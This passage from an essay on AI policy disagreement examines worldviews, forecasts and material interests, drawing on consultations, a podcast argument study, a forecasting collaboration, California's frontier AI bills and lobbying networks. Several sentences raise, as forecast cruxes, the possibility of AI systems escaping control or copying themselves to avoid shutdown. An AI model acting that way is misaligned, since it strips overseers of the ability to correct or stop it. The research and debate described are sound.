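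The researchers told the model to discard comments without meaningful policy content, which removed 485 from this broad sample, including one that dismissed AI as a "huckster scam". That is reasonable in a study of policy proposals, but it makes the sample less useful for finding worldviews, since a fatalist would be unlikely to write a detailed proposal. People who answer a government request for comments are also more engaged than most Americans, so the comments don't measure public opinion.

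The sorting is uncertain. In a trial, two language models agreed on about 85 percent of the worldview labels, but they could have made the same mistakes. The "civil society" category, with 9,318 of the comments, includes JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and business associations as well as individuals and rights groups. The contrast between industry and civil society rests mainly on the submissions the researchers read themselves.

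### Looking for coalitions in European submissions

David Lake's master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?* (2026), tries to find coalitions directly. No journal has peer-reviewed it, but the method is clear enough to judge. Lake used 326 position papers that organisations sent to the European Commission in 2020, before it drafted the AI Act. He wrote rules that searched each sentence for wording associated with themes such as innovation, fundamental rights, human oversight and regulatory burden. About nine percent of sentences matched. He gave more weight to explicit demands than to descriptions, and calculated each theme's share of the matches in each paper.

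Lake then grouped the papers using k-means clustering. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the computer assigns each paper to the group whose average profile it most resembles. Because the method will produce six groups even if opinions are spread out evenly, Lake checked how distinct his six were. He found that using five groups gave almost the same structure, and concluded that boundaries exist but aren't sharp.

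Each group included several types of organisation. Non-governmental organisations wrote about 44 percent of the papers in the rights-oriented group, and businesses wrote about 15 percent. Companies and business associations made up roughly 70 percent of the industry-oriented group, whose papers stressed legal certainty and manageable costs. The largest group focused on the technical design of regulation and included companies, universities, campaigners and public authorities.

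Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise an earlier study by Bakiner, which found that, across 302 responses, different kinds of stakeholder framed their concerns about the draft AI Act in distinct ways. The two results are compatible, because companies and campaigners can differ on average while many individual organisations resemble the other side. Material interest would explain the average difference. Shared beliefs could explain the exceptions, but so could interests that a broad category like "company" doesn't capture, such as those of a firm that sells auditing services.

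Lake says his clusters are not alliances, since he had no evidence that their members coordinated. His measure is also a weak test of worldviews because it records how much of a paper's argument went to each theme. An organisation that wanted stricter human oversight and one that wanted less could therefore have similar profiles. Organisations also adapt their language to the occasion. They have reason to emphasise duties and procedures in a consultation on a future law, and Lake found that such language matched the final AI Act more closely than broad ethical or strategic claims did. An organisation with an egalitarian worldview may therefore be hard to identify from what it writes to the Commission.

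### Hearings, and the year of ChatGPT

American hearings from 2023 show more open conflict. *Game changer* (Wang, 2024) analysed that year's congressional testimony and AI manifestos, partly through semantic networks, which link words or ideas that occur together. It found sharp divisions among several pro-technology groups, which stressed innovation and economic benefits, and several pro-rights groups, which stressed human rights and safety. This puts safety and rights on the same side, whereas Oldenburg and Papyshev separate those who fear extinction from those who object to present harms. Both groupings can be right, because the two camps both want more regulation but for different reasons.

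Selection is also a problem here, because committees choose their witnesses, often to hear from opposing sides, so a hearing can look more polarised than the field it draws on. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examines how participants' shared understandings in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 affected early attempts at regulation. A study that looks only for opposing camps would miss these shared understandings.

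Republican and Democratic legislators also talk about AI in starkly different ways, according to an analysis of 28 hearings described in Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023). Those differences don't necessarily lead to different votes. The analysis also found that Congress moved during the year from talk of a new federal agency toward rules for particular sectors and risks. Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, which had reason to welcome that shift.

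Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found little change in the narratives of European Parliament documents between 2020 and 2024, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German internet research institute CAIS. Throughout, the documents expressed confidence in AI's potential, presented AI as governable, and called for coordinated regulation. If expectations about AI drive what politicians say, an advance as visible as ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 should have changed these narratives.

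This fits the idea that people interpret new technology through beliefs they already hold, but a parliament's documents are a weak test of it. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the Parliament was already working within the Act's terms when ChatGPT appeared. Official documents also have to satisfy several parties, and their language may stay the same while individual members change their minds. ChatGPT was also a successful product, not an accident, so members could have seen it as confirming both their hopes and the need for rules.

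The main characters in the documents were heroes and beneficiaries, so the texts reveal little about blame, which matters most in cultural theory. They do show politicians who admired the technology and still regulated it. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) argue that the European Union's approach reflects the same faith in technical solutions that they associate with the American industry. If they are right, European legislators and accelerationists share part of their vision of the future but disagree about who should control how it is reached.

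## Whether the camps differ over values or over predictions

The strongest rival to the worldview explanation is that the camps want much the same things but expect different things from AI. Two people who both hope AI will cure diseases and fear a catastrophe can take opposite sides on a licensing bill if only one of them expects AI systems to escape human control. If this explanation is right, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute, whereas people who disagree over values have to bargain or outvote one another.

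### Taking arguments apart

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where opposing arguments about AI risk diverge. They studied nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The episodes are interviews, typically two to three hours long, with AI researchers, executives and other public figures. They treated each opinion as a conclusion supported by a chain of premises, and sorted the premises into five kinds.

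| Kind of premise | What it states | Example from the podcast, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What a term covers | True connection means being deeply seen and understood |
| Current fact | What is or has been the case | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Cause | What leads to what | Automation widens gaps in wealth |
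| Evaluation | What is good or bad | Contact with real people is preferable to contact with AI |

Two language models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted the conclusions and premises. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and made the final choice. The models also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, about three-quarters of which depended on at least one unstated premise.

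Two doctoral students checked the extraction by working through thirty of the summaries themselves before looking at what the models had found in them. In November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. In June 2026, they fully accepted 196 of 200 chains from a newer version and found nothing invented. However, they used the same thirty summaries both times, and because models had written those summaries, the students could not notice anything the summaries had left out. For the later steps, in which the models decided which premises clashed and why, the main check was how often the models agreed with one another, which would miss any mistake they shared.

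### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that people overstate the risk of catastrophe and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage it. In a separate episode, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, said that keeping a superintelligent system under control forever is effectively impossible. The models compared the two men's arguments premise by premise.

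The models' output lists seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Four would disappear if the two agreed on one forecast: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. LeCun expects developers to build a system as smart as a cat first and add guardrails at each step, much as engineers refined turbojets over decades. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving until they modify themselves. He thinks permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug.

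The other two disagreements don't depend on that forecast. LeCun thinks people could use good AI systems to stop any that go rogue, while Yampolskiy says that an existential risk allows no second chance. If Yampolskiy is right, LeCun also can't rely on his historical argument that people have always found countermeasures in time. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, so Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two don't disagree over values.

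### What opposing guests disagree about

The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and did the same for jobs and human relationships. They classified each pair by whether one person could hold both conclusions. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82 percent of the pairs on existential risk, but in only 37 percent of those on jobs and 26 percent of those on relationships, so many apparent opponents on the last two subjects were talking about different things.

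Where two conclusions clashed, the models looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. The table shows what percentage of root disagreements were of each kind and, in brackets, what percentage of all premises were of that kind.

| Kind of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1 (28.6) | 37.8 (29.0) | 42.3 (24.0) |
| Forecast | 25.7 (10.7) | 47.8 (18.9) | 10.7 (12.1) |
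| Current fact | 19.0 (38.6) | 7.5 (33.8) | 6.9 (34.2) |
| Evaluation | 11.1 (16.6) | 6.7 (15.8) | 33.4 (25.6) |

Definitions make up the small remainder. In the paper, the 33.4 percent for relationships is a share of all disagreements, not just root disagreements.

Disagreements about causes or forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk and 86 percent of those over jobs. Guests made value judgments on both subjects, but they clashed over them less often than expected given how common those judgments were. The result for existential risk is fairly firm. Its 7,477 pairs are far from independent because they come from fewer than 200 conclusions, but the excess of disagreements about causes and forecasts remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for this.

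Disagreements about relationships appear to be more about values. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes an AI companion, reported that 80 percent of conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute such figures in his argument, but he values contact with real people more. The researchers had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions on this subject, however, so the excess of value disagreements could be due to chance.

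### What the comparison leaves out

Some of the labels obscure value judgments. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told Fridman that AI built to win people's affection amounts to "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction", as Koçak and colleagues record his argument. The models classified this claim as a current fact, although it is at least as much a condemnation of the systems as a description of them.

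The choice of subjects matters more, because whether AI will cause human extinction is a question about the future, and people who disagree about it will naturally clash over forecasts and causes. Values are likely to matter more when people argue about what to do. The corpus includes 157 conclusions about AI regulation and 138 about the concentration of corporate and state power, but the researchers did not compare the two sides on either subject.

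One of their comparisons on jobs hints at what they might have found. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected automation to eliminate jobs. Dalio concluded that this called for emergency planning, which is a claim about policy. Two of the pair's four root disagreements were over values: whether the change was desirable, and whether it required urgent action if it benefited people on average but harmed many of them.

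Guests also left 42.5 percent of their evaluative premises unspoken, compared with about 5 percent of their forecasts. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models filled in these premises, so hidden value conflicts could still show up. That answers part of the objection. If a guest opposes licensing because it would slow medical research, a model can infer that the guest values medical research, but not how much safety the guest would give up for it.

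Unlike lobbyists and legislators, podcast guests don't have to defend a particular clause or answer to an employer or to voters. Guests from industry were less likely than others to draw pessimistic conclusions. This fits the idea that material interest shapes people's views, although optimists may also be more likely to go into the industry.

### Eight weeks of argument

Koçak and colleagues find support in an earlier project that brought opponents together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse humanity would not recover from. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported on the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement,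 including staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the eleven "skeptics" were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events.

The participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the skeptics and fell from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned. Little of that fall was due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

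This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* is a study of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About a third reported that beliefs had shifted, a quarter said they had not, and most of the rest said the answer was complicated.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. Both groups saw about a 90 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about when AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by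 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

Much of the gap was about timing. When participants considered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a collapse in population or well-being, the median estimates were 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the skeptics.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts together. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or by a similar body, that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points, and learning whether this had happened would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

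Other news would probably drive them further apart. Concerned participants said they would worry much less if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question said such a shift would not change their forecast at all. The two groups largely did not trust each other's analyses, according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

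The report describes some of these differences as "fundamental worldview disagreements", a phrase that refers here to assumptions and ways of reasoning rather than attitudes to rank or markets. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected that this greater trust would be a general difference in outlook only if the concerned also trusted such arguments on other subjects. The institute left open how much motivated reasoning contributed, and listed the influence of social and personality factors as a question for later research. The project is therefore good evidence that the two groups expected different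 things, but weaker evidence that social values played no part in their disagreement.

These forecasts are now more than three years old. The institute's larger 2022 tournament offers a partial check, because 38 of its questions have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. For four measures of that progress, specialists had given the eventual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. Across all the resolved questions, people's accuracy was unrelated to how much existential risk they expected, even though the AI results seem to favor the concerned side.

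The institute now also runs a continuing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's eighth round repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time. Repeated questions can show whether opposing groups' forecasts move together as evidence comes in, which an eight-week project could hardly do.

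### Opposed forecasts, shared policies

People with opposite forecasts about AI do not always want very different rules, so forecasts alone cannot determine what people want from the law. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, is an example. Some of its authors had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly surpasses humans. Two others, Narayanan and Kapoor, expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least the next fifty years. Another author, Nicholas Carlini, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft.

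The two groups nevertheless agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate their systems, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. At an earlier two-day workshop, several of the authors had looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none, though they still disagreed "wildly" about the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. They, too, use "worldview" to mean a set of expectations about AI.

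Different forecasts don't explain why anyone would oppose disclosure and audits, so opponents must have another reason, such as the cost or a dislike of government oversight. Forecasts probably matter more for drastic measures such as licensing or a pause, which the essay doesn't include in its list of shared policies.

### How much to give up

An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* called it striking that the divisions persist although the two sides share an interest in avoiding catastrophe. But people who share that interest may disagree about how much freedom or economic growth to give up for it. On a simple calculation, a person should support a licence for frontier models if

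p × f × L > C

where p is the probability of a catastrophe without the licence, f is the fraction of that risk the licence would remove, L is the harm a catastrophe would do, and C is the cost of the licence in lost growth and liberty, measured in the same units as L.

Suppose the licence would remove a tenth of the risk, and a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. At the concerned group's final estimate of 20 percent, the licence would save 160 million lives on average. At the skeptics' 0.12 percent, it would save about a million. A gap that large could put people with identical values on opposite sides. But a million lives is still a lot, so a skeptic who thought licensing would cost little would support it too. One skeptic in the 2023 project thought the policy response should be the same whether a disaster that killed 60 percent of humanity had a 1 percent or a 25 percent chance of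 happening.

Values affect the cost C most directly. An individualist will estimate C to be higher than a hierarchist would. The fraction f is a prediction, but it depends on how competent the regulator will be, and people who trust official experts are more likely to expect it to be competent.

The calculation also assumes that people weigh a small chance of a huge loss in proportion to its probability, and not everyone accepts that. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Most concern what AI can do or how fast it will spread. But one is that society can treat some risks as "speculative" and give them low priority, and another is that it shouldn't prepare for risks that are too far off. People could agree on every probability and still disagree about these two claims.

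### Could worldviews shape the forecasts?

Koçak and colleagues write that explanations based on worldviews would not predict the pattern they found. But cultural cognition predicts something similar. If people adopt the beliefs that suit their group, they will argue sincerely about causes and forecasts and may hardly mention values. The researchers say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do.

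LeCun's and Yampolskiy's views resemble two of the pictures of nature in cultural theory. LeCun describes a world that recovers from mistakes, like the individualist's ball in a deep bowl, while Yampolskiy describes one in which a single push may be final, like the egalitarian's ball on an upturned bowl. But it would be circular to infer either man's worldview from his opinion of AI and then use it to explain that opinion. LeCun's confidence could just as well come from his experience of building AI systems.

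The mutual distrust in the 2023 project is similarly ambiguous. In Kahan's experiments, people tended to follow the expert who seemed to share their values, and the skeptics may have been indifferent to what safety researchers thought for the same reason. Their indifference might also be sensible, because someone who finds a group's reasoning unconvincing has little reason to change their mind when the group changes its own. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that participants were influenced by their peers mainly because they trusted their reasoning, and less because they wanted to fit in.

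In the German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues used, fear of losing control of AI was almost unrelated to voting intention, which suggests that forecasts are fairly independent of politics. But voting intention is not the same as worldview, and neither the podcast study nor the 2023 project measured worldview.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

A person's worldview could affect a forecast at two points. It could influence the forecast they start with, or how strongly they respond to new evidence. Bayes' rule keeps the two apart:

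new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence is if the feared outcome is coming than if it is not. Suppose a model escapes from a test, and everyone agrees that this is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who started at 25 percent should then move to about 77 percent, and someone who started at 0.1 percent should move to about 1 percent. The first person moves far more in percentage points, but both have responded to the evidence in the same way, by multiplying their odds by ten. A researcher therefore has to compare changes in the odds.

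By this measure, the skeptics in 2023 said they would respond strongly to evidence. Their median forecast was 1.0 percent if evaluators found by 2030 that models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and 0.1 percent if they didn't, a tenfold difference in the odds. The concerned member of the typical pair gave 30.5 and 19.4 percent, less than a twofold difference. So the skeptics don't seem determined to ignore bad news. But the median skeptic thought there was only a 1 percent chance of such a finding, and people may not react to real evidence as they say they would.

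*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies of 6,181 Americans, run by researchers with competing hypotheses, on whether political ideology affects how far people update their beliefs in line with evidence. A similar study on AI could first measure people's attitudes to hierarchy and individualism and ask for their forecasts, then show everyone the same report of an incident. If egalitarians and individualists changed their odds by the same factor, worldview would not be distorting how they read the evidence, though it could still have influenced their first forecasts. To check that, the researchers would have to see whether worldview predicted those forecasts among people with similar knowledge and jobs.

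A second experiment could test whether values matter once forecasts are equal. Researchers would ask participants to suppose that evaluators they trust put the chance of losing control of AI at either 1 percent or 20 percent, with the figure assigned at random, and then ask whether they supported a licence. If individualists and egalitarians given the same figure still disagreed, their values would probably be influencing their policy preferences directly. If they agreed, differences in forecasts would be the more likely cause of their disagreement elsewhere. Some participants would reject the figure and answer from their own forecast, so the researchers should also ask how likely they think loss of control is.

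## The record of bills and lobbying

Experiments like these could isolate one influence at a time, which real contests over bills never do. But in a contest, people have to take positions that may hurt them. A company that favours AI rules in general has to say whether it accepts a particular clause. When legislators rewrite the clause, or an election or an accident intervenes, observers can see who changes position.

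### What business asked of the European Union

The most systematic evidence on material interest comes from Europe. In 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission invited anyone with a stake in AI to answer a questionnaire. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed the answers of 505 organisations located in the EU, about 40 percent of which were companies or business associations.

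Each organisation rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and safety risks, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). It also rated six mandatory requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of answers to get one score for concern and one for how strict a law the organisation wanted.

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI (1–5) | Strictness wanted (1–5) |
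|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were the least worried and wanted the laxest law, as we would expect if self-interest shaped their positions. They still rated the requirements as important on average, and the gap between them and NGOs was only about half a point. So self-interest seems to affect how strict a law an organisation asks for more than whether it asks for one. The real gap could be wider, since many NGOs gave ratings near the top of the scale, and a company may not want to tell the Commission that it opposes human oversight.

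However, this comparison doesn't separate interest from worldview. Tallberg and colleagues assume that firms mainly seek profit and that NGOs mainly act on principle, so the gap could come from the firms' financial interests or the NGOs' values. Someone who dislikes markets is also unlikely to take a job at a trade association.

Comparisons among businesses are more useful. The strictness technology companies wanted in AI rules (4.06) was statistically indistinguishable from what other businesses wanted (4.22). Yet technology companies were somewhat less worried about AI, and they have the most direct stake in the rules, which should have made them the keenest to weaken them. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology firms may value predictable rules. The sample also included only about 50 of these firms, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

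Differences between countries better support the explanation based on interest. A business's predicted strictness score fell from about 4.4 to about 4.1 as the strength of its country's commercial AI sector rose from 0 to 10 on an index, and the gap between business and everyone else widened. A firm's chance of profiting from a lax law may depend on how many AI start-ups its country has, but its attitude to rank or equality shouldn't. The effect is small, though, and countries with many start-ups may also have a more individualist business culture. The researchers controlled for economic development, population, corruption and democracy, but not for culture.

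### California's two bills

In American contests over AI regulation, companies that sell nearly the same product have taken opposite sides, so "business" is too broad a category. The clearest example is California, where the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener wrote two frontier AI bills in successive years. The first, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The second, SB 53, became law in 2025.

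Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* describes who lined up on each side of the first bill. The California *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the supporters and opponents of the second.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test models, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report serious incidents |
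| Outside audits | Every year | Removed before the final version |
| Large developers on record | Google, OpenAI and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously in favour | Anthropic in favour; no other listed by name |
| Balance of support | Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 3 to 1 | 56 entries in favour, 9 opposed or asking for changes |

The two tallies are not strictly comparable, because the first includes individuals and the second has three entries that appear to be the same youth organisation, Encode. But the shift from three to one against to about six to one in favour is too large for these differences to explain.

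Party explains almost none of the division over these bills. Wiener, Newsom and London Breed, the San Francisco mayor who opposed SB 1047, are all Democrats. The state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0.

It is also hard to believe that the companies' view of society changed in a year, but the bill did change. During 2025 alone, legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. These changes lowered the cost C in the earlier calculation about licences, so even someone who thought a catastrophe very unlikely had less reason to object. Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, in which case these firms gave up little by accepting them.

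Expectations about harm mattered too, at least in the argument over SB 1047. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, thought that supporters and opponents generally wanted both innovation and safety but disagreed about how likely and how near the harms were. Anthropic warned at the time of serious misuse in perhaps one to three years, while the Chamber of Progress called the bill "based on science fiction fantasies". But the US policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that a big part of the investors' opposition was "dollar sign related".

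The Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53, though that bill required far less. If it had objected to the first bill only because of a forecast, one would expect it to object less to SB 53. Perhaps it did, but it still opposed the bill.

Three other trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the association that Schruers heads) asked for changes to SB 53 partly because they thought it demanded too little of small developers. They wanted the law to depend on how risky a model is, whoever makes it. An individualist should welcome an exemption that spares newcomers, but a group that speaks for established companies has an obvious reason to want their smaller rivals covered, or to widen a bill until more firms oppose it. Still, the objection wasn't baseless, since the expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto had also warned against thresholds based on developer size.

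One reading of Anthropic's support for SB 53 is that it served the company's interests. Anthropic already bore the cost of publishing safety frameworks, and the law would stop its direct competitors from saving money by dropping theirs. Anthropic made roughly this point in its letter to the legislature, saying that without a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. This is a better version of the self-interest argument than Bannon's moat argument, because SB 53 mostly exempts the small firms that a moat would keep out.

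On the worldview reading, Anthropic's leaders are hierarchists who believe experts should manage a dangerous technology under the supervision of a public authority. They praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure and avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates", and said they would prefer federal rules to state ones. But an individualist could praise the bill for the same reasons, and its opponents in the industry would also prefer federal rules, so it is hard to infer the leaders' worldview from the letter.

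Some of the bill's other supporters also stood to gain from it. SB 53 set up a plan for a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, which supported the bill. Unions supported it too, and labour organisations were to get three seats on the body planning the cluster. Other supporters included digital rights campaigners, groups worried about human extinction, and the Parents Television and Media Council, which is best known for complaining about indecent broadcasts. It would be surprising if all these groups shared a worldview. They look much more like parties to an incompletely theorized agreement.

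### Pre-emption

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, but the vote is a bad measure of what senators wanted. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. The only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill it was attached to, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

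The budget bill then passed the Senate 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. With a margin that thin, a few Republican objectors could block any one clause, so the question is why those few objected.

Some of their reasons were practical. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and feared that the clause would put popular internet grants at risk. Supporters had already shortened the moratorium to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund, according to The Markup (2025). Most Republican governors also wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and PBS reported that Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led them. Governors have an interest in keeping their power to make laws, whatever the subject.

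Others cast their opponents as villains. After the vote Sanders wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had abandoned a compromise she negotiated with Cruz, saying it could let Big Tech continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk. Cruz blamed several parties for the defeat, including China, Newsom and left-wing groups that he said wanted to "mandate woke AI".

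Kahan and his co-authors would recognise Cruz's remark as a culturally antagonistic meme, an attempt to tie an AI rule to an older quarrel between groups. The remark didn't keep Republicans united, as Blackburn also appealed to conservatives but came to the opposite conclusion. As with the licensing law, cultural theory is compatible with a conservative taking either side. Blackburn also represents a state with a large music industry, so her concern for creators may be partly a matter of interest. She accepted pre-emption in principle but wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and privacy first.

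Supporters of pre-emption then tried several routes in turn, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025, an executive order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, a White House framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state laws were already pre-empted.

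In June, Trahan and Obernolte had proposed a three-year pre-emption of state laws in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft drew a protest letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from the same draft. The act narrowed the pre-emption to new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

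The industry's position hardly moved throughout. Schruers's association opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill in 2026, asked the governor to veto it, and published an estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that most of that sum is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI. The association's members operate in fifty states, which is enough to explain why it wants one set of rules, without appealing to a worldview.

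State politicians' positions are harder to explain. Two Democratic governors moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2026. Ned Lamont of Connecticut stopped an AI bill in 2024 by threatening to veto it, but signed the 2026 bill over the industry's protest. Jared Polis of Colorado reluctantly signed a broad AI law in 2024, then signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The lawsuits are the most likely reason for the change in Colorado. Lamont may have changed his mind or preferred the second bill.

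Even a firm opponent of pre-emption, such as Fiefia, the Utah Republican, may not be defending states' rights on principle. Keith reported that at the December 2026 panel, Fiefia said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety and fraud. He objected to a three-year freeze, and his objection rested on a forecast of how fast AI will change: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

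Party has the most effect on which bills can pass. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act followed elections that gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

### Two AI companies, two campaign networks

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic financed rival political networks. If their material interest were simply that of AI developers, they should have financed the same candidates. The first big AI super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) was Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from OpenAI's investors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes how a rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to counter it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit,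 on condition that none of it went to elections.

The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
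| Of whom elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, was running in a Democratic primary, so party can't explain who paid to help or defeat him. Both networks also worked in both parties. Leading the Future has a Republican and a Democratic arm, and a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one run Public First. But the donors Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife gave mostly to Republicans in their donations outside the networks, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

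A narrower version of the interest explanation is more plausible. Leading the Future's investors have money in many start-ups, the companies least able to afford compliance. Anthropic's reputation rests on safety, so stricter rules would cost it less than most companies and might help it win customers. But this reasoning comes close to finding an interest for every position after the fact. OpenAI, for example, also has large customers who care about safety, and it could have competed with Anthropic to be the more careful company.

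Worldview explains Andreessen's position well, since his manifesto reads like an individualist's. It doesn't obviously explain why Brockman and Amodei are divided. NDTV Profit calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI", and the two men run companies that are racing to build the same technology. A difference in how dangerous they expect that technology to be is at least as plausible an explanation, and it would fit Anthropic's record since 2024.

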